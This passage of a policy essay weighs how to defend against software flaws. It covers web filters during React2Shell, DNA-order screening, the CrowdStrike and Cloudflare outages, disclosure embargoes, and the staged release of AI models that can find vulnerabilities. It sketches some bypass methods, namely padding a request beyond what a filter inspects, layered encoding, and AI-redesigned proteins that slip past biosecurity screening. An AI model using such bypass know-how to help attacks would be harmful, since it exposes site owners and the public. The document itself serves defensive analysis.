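The rule seems to have come before any attack. Cloudflare saw no attempts to use the flaw before the disclosure. Singh, Yadav and colleagues independently found no such traffic before 3 December when they monitored two blocks of otherwise unused internet addresses for *Internet-Scale Measurement of React2Shell Exploitation Using an Active Network Telescope* (2026). With only 635 addresses, they would have detected wide scanning but probably missed an attack on a few chosen victims. A working public exploit appeared about 30 hours after the disclosure, according to Davidson's own page, *React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182)* (2025).

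Cloudflare's filters then matched 582 million requests in less than nine days, according to its *React2Shell and related RSC vulnerabilities threat brief*. Many came from security companies' scanners, so the total is a count of probes and a poor guide to the number of criminals.

Attackers and researchers both looked for ways round the filters. VulnCheck, a company that tracks exploits, saw an attacker pad a request with a large block of random data, because some filters inspect only the beginning of a request. Cloudflare's filter inspected the first 128 kilobytes, and the company began raising that limit to a megabyte.

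Vercel offered $50,000 for each new technique that got past its filter. Vercel's *Our $1 million hacker challenge for React2Shell* reports that 116 researchers submitted 156 reports containing 20 distinct techniques. In one, Davidson and a partner repeatedly encoded the malicious text, using more layers than the filter would decode. Vercel issued 20 updates in the first 48 hours, and its average response time fell from two hours to thirty minutes. Twenty holes is a lot for a filter that was already blocking millions of attempts, but an operator can close such a hole for every customer within the hour. Nobody can fix a faulty patch on a million separate machines that quickly.

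Similar holes exist beyond React. *WAFFLED* (2025) describes a search for requests that a web filter and the application behind it interpret differently, and reports 1,207 confirmed ways to bypass five well-known filters, including those from Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Cloudflare.

Vercel also added a defence inside the running application, which blocks the step that every known version of the attack needs. It covers 96% of the company's traffic and records any attack that gets past the filter. Based on those records, Vercel calls the filter highly effective, but it gives no figure for e.

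Nobody has published the total share of React sites behind some filter either. Godinho estimated in *CVE-2025-55182* that more than half of internet-facing React installations were vulnerable. CyberScoop reported that Shadowserver, a non-profit that scans the internet, found vulnerable code at more than 644,000 domains on the Monday after the disclosure. Davidson cautioned that such scans count sites whose hosts had already blocked the attack in other ways. By mid-December, Palo Alto Networks had confirmed attacks on more than 60 organisations, according to CyberScoop's *Inside Vercel’s sleep-deprived race to contain React2Shell*. The true number is surely higher, since many victims won't have called Palo Alto Networks, but the confirmed count is small beside 644,000 domains. The filters probably explain much of the difference, but it is impossible to work out how much without knowing q and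 e.

### Who has to switch it on?

A filter deploys at chokepoint speed only if the operator turns it on for everyone. During Log4Shell, Google Cloud wrote a rule that each customer had to add to their security policy. In the React case, Microsoft advised customers of its Azure cloud to apply custom filter rules themselves. This seems to conflict with Vercel's claim that every major platform had protections in place by the time of the disclosure, although Microsoft may have had other protections. A rule that customers must apply has its own uptake half-life, much as a patch does, but it needs no restart and is less likely to break the application.

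Operators have a reason to leave the choice to customers, because a rule that blocks legitimate visitors costs the customer money. After Log4Shell, Cloudflare introduced a free set of rules that is on by default for new sites and that customers can turn off. TechRadar quotes a company representative as saying it was designed to produce as few false alarms as possible. Having protection on by default seems right for an emergency, since the owners least likely to change a setting are also the least likely to patch.

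Internet providers could protect far more than websites by refusing to carry a type of traffic at all, and they may have done so in January 2026 with telnet, an old and insecure way of logging in to a machine remotely. hrbrmstr and Orbie (2026), in *2026-01-14*, report that telnet traffic reaching GreyNoise's sensors fell by 59% on 14 January and stayed down. Telnet traffic from eighteen networks stopped entirely. A serious telnet flaw became public six days later. Large carriers may have had advance warning and blocked the protocol, but no carrier has confirmed this, and coincidence or a measurement fault would also fit. If carriers did block telnet, they stopped more than half of the observed traffic within a day. An attacker could get round such a block by working from a network it didn't reach, and anyone who still used telnet legitimately would have lost it without explanation.

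### Automatic updates

An automatic update combines the two kinds of defence. The software's maker decides when to send it and whether it is compulsory, but the device must still be switched on, download the update and often restart. The one-day uptake among Windows Update users implies a half-life of about ten hours. Chrome and Android updates were much slower, because some copies of Chrome were rarely opened and Android updates depended on phone manufacturers.

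Automatic updating shortens installation, the longest delay in the model, because owners who do nothing still get the patch. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act will require makers of many digital products to install security updates automatically by default where practicable, and to let users postpone them or opt out. Its main rules apply from December 2027.

The opt-out matters for a hospital that can't let a scanner restart during an examination. But it also means the slowest owners may stay slow, particularly organisations that manage updates centrally and turn off automatic ones. Automatic updating doesn't help a device whose maker has stopped issuing patches, so it shortens the half-life without necessarily raising the ceiling.

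Attackers have avoided automatic updates mostly by targeting what the updates don't reach, such as forgotten copies of software and unsupported phones. NotPetya's makers instead took over an update channel. A chokepoint that can send a fix to every customer in an hour can send malware just as quickly, so the security of the update server matters more than that of any machine it serves.

### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

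Biology has a similar chokepoint. Laboratories usually order long stretches of DNA from a supplier, which can compare the requested sequence with those of dangerous viruses and toxins and check who the customer is. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, agree to do both. The group says its members have about 80% of the world's gene-synthesis capacity.

Even a perfect filter with q = 0.8 would miss a fifth of DNA orders placed with suppliers at random. But a malicious buyer won't choose at random, and if they can find a supplier that doesn't screen and will ship to them, q for that buyer is zero. Software attackers have less freedom, because they want to break into particular sites and must go through whatever filter those sites use.

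Members can also miss dangerous orders. In 2023, in a test that the FBI knew about, Kevin Esvelt's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 shipped them. Some suppliers may have been right to trust the customer, since the fragments were harmless by themselves and the buyer was a real biosecurity organisation, but the result still suggests that the sequence screening was poor.

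In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025), Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues used publicly available AI tools to redesign 72 proteins of concern. They generated more than 70,000 variants with different sequences from the natural proteins but similar predicted structures. Many passed the screening software that suppliers used. The researchers told the software's developers before publishing and worked with them on updates, after which the screening tools caught on average about 97% of the variants most likely to work. The team made none of the proteins, so nobody knows how many of the variants would have been dangerous.

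In this episode, as in Vercel's bounty, outsiders found a way round the filter and a handful of developers closed it for every supplier that uses their tools. With q = 0.8 and e = 0.97, screening would stop about 78% of randomly placed orders. The two cases differ in the second factor of the formula, 1 − C. Website owners can install a patch to protect themselves from attacks the filter misses, but people have no equivalent unless somebody has already developed a vaccine or a treatment, so 1 − C stays close to one and protection depends almost entirely on the filter.

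The law has mostly let suppliers decide whether to screen. In the United States, a 2024 framework would have required federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that screen. An executive order of May 2025 called for a revised version within 90 days, but none had appeared by the deadline. Britain issued voluntary guidance in 2024. The European Commission proposed binding rules in December 2025 as part of a Biotech Act. A funding condition moves honest buyers to suppliers that screen, which may push other suppliers to start screening, but it doesn't apply to a private buyer who avoids federal money.

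Benchtop synthesisers, machines that print DNA in the laboratory, remove the chokepoint. Current ones mostly make short strands that a skilled user has to join together. Manufacturers could build in screening that checks each sequence against a central list. For machines already sold, this would be an endpoint defence, with the usual problem that some owners don't install updates.

### When a chokepoint fails

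On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a small file describing a new attack technique. Its software on Windows computers was built to handle 20 pieces of information, but the file referred to a 21st, so the software tried to read memory it shouldn't have and the computers crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that by then it had disabled about 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines but enough to ground flights and disrupt hospitals around the world.

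The withdrawal didn't help machines that had already crashed, because they couldn't stay running long enough to fetch a correction. Somebody had to restart most of them in a special mode and delete the file. Because this had to be done machine by machine, the repair was slower than the spread of the damage through the chokepoint. CrowdStrike's chief executive said on 25 July, six days after the withdrawal, that 97% of its Windows installations were back online.

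Cloudflare had a milder failure on 5 December 2025 while responding to React2Shell. As engineers were raising the amount of data its filter could read, they turned off an internal testing tool that was interfering with the change. They did so through a system that sends changes to every server within seconds, with no gradual rollout. This triggered an old bug, and for about 25 minutes sites accounting for 28% of the web traffic Cloudflare serves returned errors, according to Cloudflare (2025). Reversing the change restored service almost immediately because the fault was on Cloudflare's own servers. A longer outage two weeks earlier had also begun with a security change that went everywhere at once.

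Sending changes to a few machines first would limit such accidents. If CrowdStrike had sent its file to 1% of those devices and waited two hours before continuing, it would have crashed about 85,000 of them, and the rest would have received the new protection two hours later. That delay does little harm when attackers need half a day to write an exploit, but more when they have already broken in. Cloudflare said after its outage that it would give rapid threat responses the same checks as ordinary software releases, so some of those 30-second rules will presumably take longer to roll out.

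Chokepoints also concentrate power. A company that can block an attack on a fifth of the web can block other traffic too, and it usually has to be able to read a request to inspect it. Advance notice of a flaw depends on personal contacts, so a small hosting company without them learns of the flaw when the public does. Talha Tariq, who led Vercel's response, told CyberScoop that he had relied on personal relationships with security leaders at the large companies, and that the industry needed something more sustainable.

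Protection may also encourage owners to put off patching. Vercel warns that platform protections "only buy time", and Cloudflare says its filter is no substitute for patching. I have found no measurement of whether customers follow this advice.

The model does show how much slowing would matter. With q = 0.6 and e = 0.8, the half-life would have to rise from 100 days to about 470 for exposure on day 120 to be as high as without the filter. A rise to only about 150 days would cancel the filter's benefit for total exposure over the following years. A filter can therefore reduce exposure for months but increase the eventual harm.

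The filter may also stop working, and a temporary filter helps little unless owners use the time to protect their machines. If attackers find a lasting way round it 30 days after they get the capability, total exposure in the worked example falls only from 63 days to 57.

### Limiting what a breach can reach

In May 2026, after testing Claude Mythos Preview on its own code, Cloudflare argued that security teams were putting too much effort into speed. Some had set a goal of getting a patch into production within two hours of a flaw's publication. If testing a patch for side effects takes a day, a team can meet that goal only by skipping the test, and an untested patch can cause faults worse than the original flaw. When Cloudflare let the model write some patches, a few fixed one problem but quietly broke something else. Cloudflare recommends blocking attacks before they reach the application,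 and designing systems so that a flaw in one part doesn't give access to the rest.

The second recommendation is *containment*. It adds a second factor to the model, so that expected damage is exposure multiplied by the share of an organisation's systems that one breach can reach. If damage is proportional to that share, cutting it to a tenth prevents as much harm as 3.3 half-lives of patching, or about 330 days in the worked example. Containment would have helped Maersk a great deal in 2017. Cloudflare's experience with Log4Shell is a smaller example. Shah and Calderon found vulnerable copies of Log4j inside the company, but limits on outgoing connections stopped servers from contacting an attacker's machine to fetch the next stage of an attack.

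Unlike patching, containment also works against undiscovered flaws. But it is slow to introduce, because each organisation has to work out which of its systems need to communicate and separate the rest. For most owners, containment is therefore an endpoint defence with a longer half-life than patching. Cloudflare acknowledges that its recommended design consists almost entirely of its own products.

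The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, puts more weight on repair in *Core Collapse* (2026). It describes a breach as an "OR-of-ANDs", meaning that an attacker needs only one path to succeed, but every step on that path has to work. Suppose there are 20 independent paths, each with two barriers that fail 10% of the time. The chance that at least one path is open is 18%. A third barrier on each path reduces it to 2%, which favours containment. But if AI discovers ten times as many paths and nobody repairs the flaws behind them, the chance with two barriers rises to 87%. The Alliance accepts that stronger boundaries remove attackers' easy routes, but warns that the odds still favour attackers if AI produces thousands of findings and "remediation remains stuck".

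Barriers have flaws too. Some of the first groups to scan for React2Shell targeted password managers and the devices that let staff connect to a company network from outside, both of which are meant to contain intruders. Owners have to patch these as well, and probably first.

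## Embargoes and the staged release of AI models

Cloudflare could block React2Shell before any known attack because Vercel had told it about the flaw privately. The warning was part of an *embargo*, an agreed period when only those preparing a flaw's fix know about it. In April 2026 Anthropic applied a similar idea to a model when it gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected defenders. Software developers have used embargoes for decades, and their experience offers some guidance on how long such a period can last and what tends to end it.

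### From private report to publication

Coordinated disclosure begins with a private report. On 11 August 2026 the security company Calif told the developers of the web language PHP that an attacker could take over a server by making it run out of memory at a particular moment. Calif sent a working demonstration three days later, and the developers confirmed it the next day, according to OKDIARIO's *Escondidos más de una década en el lenguaje que mueve el 70%*. This flaw and a related one became known as PHP2Shell.

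An embargo followed while the developers wrote a fix and others prepared to deliver it. Companies that package PHP for their own users got the patch early. Mint's *Decade-old PHP bug puts websites at risk* reports that Cloudflare, Amazon, Microsoft and other operators built temporary protections. The fix took about two months because it required major changes to the core of PHP. The developers planned the last step, publishing the fix and the details together for everyone, for 22 October, day 72.

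People who find a flaw usually set a deadline so that the vendor can't postpone the fix indefinitely. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, gives vendors 90 days under the policy it adopted in 2021. If the vendor releases a fix in time, the team waits another 30 days before publishing details so that users can install it. If attackers are already using the flaw, the vendor gets only 7 days. CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, normally publishes after 45 days whether or not a patch exists, to balance the public's need for a warning against the vendor's need for time. Anthropic follows the 90-day convention for flaws that its models find, but if a patch comes out earlier, it waits about 45 days after the patch before publishing.

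Arora, Telang and Xu (2008) make the economic case for a deadline in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*. A vendor pays for the patch, but its customers bear much of the loss from attacks, so the vendor tends to release the patch later than is best overall. A credible threat to publish makes delay more expensive for the vendor. Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010) later found that vendors were nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch on any given day once a flaw was public.

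This argument fits PHP less well than it fits a company that could patch sooner but prefers to spend its money elsewhere. The PHP Foundation has one full-time employee and 14 part-time contractors, according to Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago*. One of its developers had noticed signs of the problem in 2024, but the team knew of no practical attack and couldn't agree on how to fix it. A deadline might have forced a decision, but there was no outside finder to set one.

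The 2008 model also implies a shorter deadline when some users can protect themselves without a patch. Soon after PHP2Shell, PHP's developers described another flaw in PHP's *News Archive* (2026) before they had fixed it, because it affected few configurations and owners could block it by changing one setting.

Withholding a flaw's details for 30 or 45 days after a patch now gives defenders less time than that. In July 2026 Searchlight Cyber withheld its account of a WordPress flaw over a weekend so that site owners could update. It acknowledges in *Exploit brokers pay $500,000 for a WordPress RCE* (2026) that Calif and Hacktron each reproduced the full attack in the meantime.

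### How long should an embargo last?

Suppose that a secret has the same chance, λ, of getting out on any day, through a leak or because somebody else finds the flaw. It survives T days with probability

e^(−λT)

The secret has a 91% chance of lasting 90 days if the daily hazard is 0.1%, but only a 41% chance if it is 1%. The hazard depends partly on how many people know the secret. If each informed organisation has a 0.01% chance of leaking it on a given day, the hazard is 0.1% with ten organisations and 1% with a hundred.

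A public leak at least lets owners start to defend themselves. The more dangerous case is an attacker who finds the flaw and keeps quiet, since every system then stays open until the embargo ends. Let F(T) be the probability that this has happened by day T, and u(T) the share of users whose supplier doesn't yet have a fix ready. One more day of embargo adds a day of secret exposure for everyone with probability F(T). It also saves the share u(T) from a day of public exposure. If a day of public exposure is k times as harmful, because many more attackers know about the flaw, the best day to publish is when

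F(T) = k · u(T)

The table assumes that half of the remaining suppliers finish preparing every 14 days. Owners still need time to install the fix, but that delay does not depend on the embargo's length.

| Daily chance that an attacker finds the flaw | Best embargo if k = 1 | Best embargo if k = 10 |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.1% | 58 days | 95 days |
| 1% | 28 days | 62 days |
| 5% | 14 days | 48 days |

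A fifty-fold increase in the hazard shortens the best embargo to about a quarter of its length when k is 1, but only to half when k is 10. Tom's Hardware's claim that AI has made the 90-day window pointless is therefore too strong. Faster discovery is a reason to shorten embargoes and prepare fixes more quickly, but publishing immediately would leave many users without a fix to install.

### Rediscovery before AI and in 2026

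Estimates from before AI mostly imply low hazards. The RAND Corporation's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017) studied more than 200 privately held exploits and estimated that outsiders find about 5.7% of the underlying flaws within a year. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) examined more than 4,300 flaws from public records and found that 15% to 20% were independently rediscovered within a year. For Android, the figure was 20% within 90 days. If these rates were constant, the probability that a flaw stays secret for 90 days would be about 99% in RAND's data, 95% across the public records and 80% for Android. The spread makes sense because many people search popular phone software, while a private exploit developer has reason to prefer flaws that others are unlikely to find.

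PHP2Shell suggests that the hazard can now be much higher. Infobae's *Una inteligencia artificial encontró en dos días cómo explotar una falla* (2026) reports that a researcher warned of the underlying weakness in July 2004, but that it stayed unresolved for 22 years because turning it into an attack took so much repetitive work. Calif began an AI-assisted audit on 30 July 2026 and, by its own timeline, found an attack on 1 August. OpenAI independently reported the same cause on 11 August, the same day as Calif, according to @IT's *PHP脆弱性問題は“また起こる” 事件の裏にあったエンジニアの根深い課題*, which follows the PHP developers' account. The security company Wiz reported another route of attack on 24 August.

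Wiz's timeline dates its discovery to 19 August. UA.News' *AI found a longstanding PHP vulnerability; patch released early*, citing *Time*, says the work began in early August, when a researcher asked an AI agent to test an attack on a different program. Eight hours later, the agent reported that the attack had failed but that it had found a problem in PHP. Even going by the later date, Wiz was only 18 days behind Calif.

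These discoveries weren't fully independent. Calif and Wiz both used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, though Wiz also used Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Calif was also working in Patch the Planet, an OpenAI programme for securing open-source software, which gave OpenAI's own researchers a reason to look at PHP in the same weeks. Accounts differ on whether Wiz found the same flaw or a related one. One rediscovery in 18 days would imply a hazard of more than 5% a day, but PHP2Shell is famous partly because several teams found it, so that rate is surely too high for flaws in general.

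Attackers could still have found the flaw the same way. Calif's researcher, Ryan Austin, told reporters that he had used no AI system closed to the public. On 17 October, day 67 of the embargo, somebody tried the attack on one of Amazon's decoy servers through an anonymising network. *AI Found Catastrophic Vulnerabilities in PHP, Running on 70% of All Websites* (Richter, 2026) quotes Amazon as saying that it doesn't know how this person learned of the flaw. The person may have learned of it through a leak, or someone else may also have rediscovered it.

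### How the PHP embargo broke down

Three days later, at about 15:00 UTC on 20 October, the flaws' identification numbers began to leak online without technical details. One of the people who posted them, a self-employed consultant, later apologised and explained that a contact had said there was no embargo (Tom's Hardware's *Consultant comes clean for sparking worldwide panic*). PHP's developers brought the release forward by a day.

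Two more mistakes followed. Mynavi News' *PHPの重大脆弱性、情報流出と修正版の先行公開で混乱* (2026) reports that Calif accidentally published a video of its attack at about 20:00. The next morning Chainguard, a company that distributes secured software, released the fix more than six hours before the agreed time, so attackers could study it while most owners still had no fix to install. Some owners shut down their websites, including the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, which took its economic database offline.

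Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, said he had released the fix because he believed attackers were already exploiting the flaws. Others in the embargo disputed his evidence. According to 24 Chasa's *Изкуственият интелект откри критичен пропуск в програмния език PHP*, he apologised but denied harming other defenders, and called the standard of proof for such a decision a grey area. The PHP team had said in its advance notice that it might release early if details became public or attacks began (Help Net Security's *A critical PHP security release is coming today* (2026)). That rule covered PHP's own release, but not what a distributor should do on its own evidence.

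Akamai's *TLP Is Not a Suggestion* takes a stricter view. Akamai, which helped with the response, concedes that embargoes aren't legally binding and last only because participants choose to honor them. It argues that a company that breaks one for publicity gets a day of attention but leaves everyone outside the group exposed for hours. Akamai has an interest in preserving embargoes because it sells protection that depends on early notice, but the PHP case supports its point about exposure.

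The embargo still largely worked. The leak shortened a 72-day plan by one day, the patches were ready, and Cloudflare had protections in place hours before the announcement. Cloudflare saw thousands of attempted attacks in the ten hours before publication and millions within about a day of it. About three weeks after the patch, ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* reported only a handful of confirmed break-ins. That is probably partly because the attack is hard to carry out on real websites, and more victims may still be found.

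### Project Glasswing and Daybreak

A staged model release follows a similar sequence. The developer learns that its model can attack software, gives access to people who can repair that software, and later releases the model widely. OpenAI calls the time gained the "Defender's Window", according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws*. This window is close to Toner's adaptation buffer.

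Anthropic started Project Glasswing with a group of mostly large technology companies, including Apple and CrowdStrike, and more than 40 other organisations. They received credits to use Mythos Preview, which IAPS estimates cost about five times as much to run as Claude Opus 4.6. IAPS notes that the full list of participants isn't public, which makes it hard to judge how much of the money reached open-source projects.

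Anthropic set no end date for the restricted period. In May it promised a general release of models at this level once it had "far stronger safeguards" against misuse, and planned to add partners in the meantime with the help of the US and allied governments. Neither step depended on how many flaws the partners had fixed. Anthropic also let approved security professionals use its public models without some of the usual restrictions. In August it was still widening defenders' access to Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, so it seems to have loosened the limits on access in stages.

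OpenAI let in more defenders from the start. *Beyond Glasswing* (Ee and Kraprayoon, 2026) describes a programme that gives qualifying defenders different levels of access to GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of OpenAI's model for security work. OpenAI's Daybreak programme applies a similar policy to later models. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the public version refused advanced hacking requests, and OpenAI said it would expand access and relax these limits through Daybreak. Under such tiers, OpenAI can keep the public version restricted for as long as it likes. According to @IT, the work on PHP2Shell used both companies' restricted tools, Claude Mythos and Daybreak Red.

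Competing models limited what Anthropic's restriction could achieve, starting with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April. By July, Searchlight Cyber could use GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to find a way to take over WordPress sites in about ten hours for $25. According to Techzine's *GPT-5.6 Sol discovered a wp2shell exploit in ten hours*, OpenAI allowed broader security use of this model than Anthropic did of Claude Fable 5.

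### Where the comparison fails

An embargo on one flaw can end when its patch is ready, but no single patch fixes all the flaws a model finds. Suppose a model has revealed 1,000 unpatched flaws, and attackers have a 0.1% chance of finding each one on a given day. They will find one a day on average, and the chance that all 1,000 stay secret for a week is less than 0.1%. The developer also can't wait until every flaw is fixed, because repairs lag behind discoveries, as they did in Glasswing, and a better search will find more flaws.

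Members of an embargo agree on a date, and those who break it may lose the trust of people they need. A rival AI company has made no such promise and may win customers by releasing first. A developer of open-weight models may even want to show that it has caught up. Ee and Kraprayoon put the usual lag of open-weight models at about eight months, somewhat longer than most measurements from 2026, but no member of Glasswing can extend that lag.

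When a flaw's embargo ends, defenders outside it usually get the fix. Defenders outside a model programme get fixes only for software that a participant has examined, and in the meantime they can't use the model on their own code. Madhavapeddy, the OCaml maintainer whose agents found an exploit from a rumour, publicly asked Project Glasswing for access, according to a reader's comment on Schneier's blog. IAPS found that Glasswing also appeared to leave out Siemens, Rockwell and Schneider Electric, which make control equipment for power grids and water plants. A water utility would gain little from better-tested web browsers if nobody had examined its pump controllers.

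The developer also has a commercial interest in the choice of members. Anthropic's partners are potential customers, and a reputation for having a model too dangerous to sell is good publicity. Ee and Kraprayoon add that restricted access makes claims about a model's danger hard for outsiders to check. The conflict of interest isn't new, since people who find single flaws also seek publicity, but they rarely control a tool that every other defender wants. Anthropic gave up some revenue by not selling Mythos Preview to everyone, which is evidence that it took the danger seriously but doesn't show that it chose the members who most needed help.

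### Broader access for defenders

Ee and Kraprayoon want governments and AI companies to bring many more defenders into these programmes. They would start with companies that protect many customers, such as cloud providers, and essential services such as energy, water and transport. IAPS proposes a separate programme like Glasswing for industrial equipment, run by US national laboratories with AI developers and manufacturers.

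The main objection to adding members is that each one could leak or misuse what it is given. If each organisation has a 0.01% daily chance of leaking a shared secret, 50 organisations have a 64% chance of keeping it for 90 days, and 500 have a 1% chance. This calculation overstates the risk of sharing a model, because each member mainly learns about flaws in its own software, and the developer can watch for misuse and withdraw access. But a stolen account at a small utility could give an attacker a powerful tool, and 5,000 members may be much harder for a developer to check than 50.

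Many of the new members also couldn't use the model by themselves. A hospital, for example, needs people who can supervise an AI tool and fit it into daily work without disrupting care. Ee and Kraprayoon therefore propose sending engineers to such organisations and paying for tools built for them. Their example is UPGRADE, a US government programme that is spending more than $40 million on automated patching for hospitals, with simulated hospitals for testing. This work takes time, so it may help more with the next generation of models than with the current one.

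### Release tied to measured coverage

A developer could release a model once coverage reaches a certain level instead of on a set date. Anthropic already plans to publish details of individual flaws once their patches are widely deployed, and it could apply a similar condition to the model that found them. This rule is appealing because it targets the unprotected share directly.

But coverage might never reach the target. About four weeks after the PHP2Shell patch, more than half of the 50 million or more exposed servers still lacked it, according to figures from the internet-scanning company Censys in Cybernews' *PHP won't let admins catch a break* (2026). Tom's Hardware reports that 73% of PHP installations ran versions that PHP's developers no longer supported. An AI developer that waited for 90% coverage could wait for years while its rivals released equivalent models. A release deadline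 would solve that problem, but with coverage growing this slowly, the deadline would usually arrive before coverage reached the target.

Coverage is also hard to measure. Christiaan Beek of Rapid7 told ITPro that PHP version numbers proved unreliable and that external scans produced both false positives and false negatives. For example, a distributor can add a fix to an old version, so a protected server may look vulnerable. For flaws that nobody has found yet, there is no coverage to measure. A narrower condition, such as fixes for the most serious known flaws at the largest operators, would be easier to check but would leave out many of the small organisations that patch last.

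### Notice to governments

CISA and the White House took part in preparing the PHP2Shell release. OpenAI now wants a standard procedure for critical flaws found by AI, in which developers, researchers and government bodies share information before publication, according to *В PHP устранили критическую уязвимость, найденную ИИ-моделями* (2026), an article on the Russian site iXBT. Governments could also receive notice of a new model's abilities and warn organisations that have no access to it. After the Mythos announcement, the US Treasury urged major banks to test their systems before any public release.

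Giving governments early notice is risky because they also attack computer systems. IAPS describes a Chinese system that sends newly discovered flaws to the state, which either reports them to the developer or keeps them for its own operations. Other governments also keep some flaws secret. Any intelligence agency would have valued a way into most of the world's websites during the embargo. Notifying one government also does little to help the others. During the PHP emergency, Australia's cybersecurity agency took down the website that carried its own advice, and some Dutch government services went offline.

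Governments could receive only the name of the affected product and a release date. Officials could then schedule staff and maintenance without learning how the attack works. But even this limited notice might help an attacker if it leaked, since a rumour was enough in the OCaml case.
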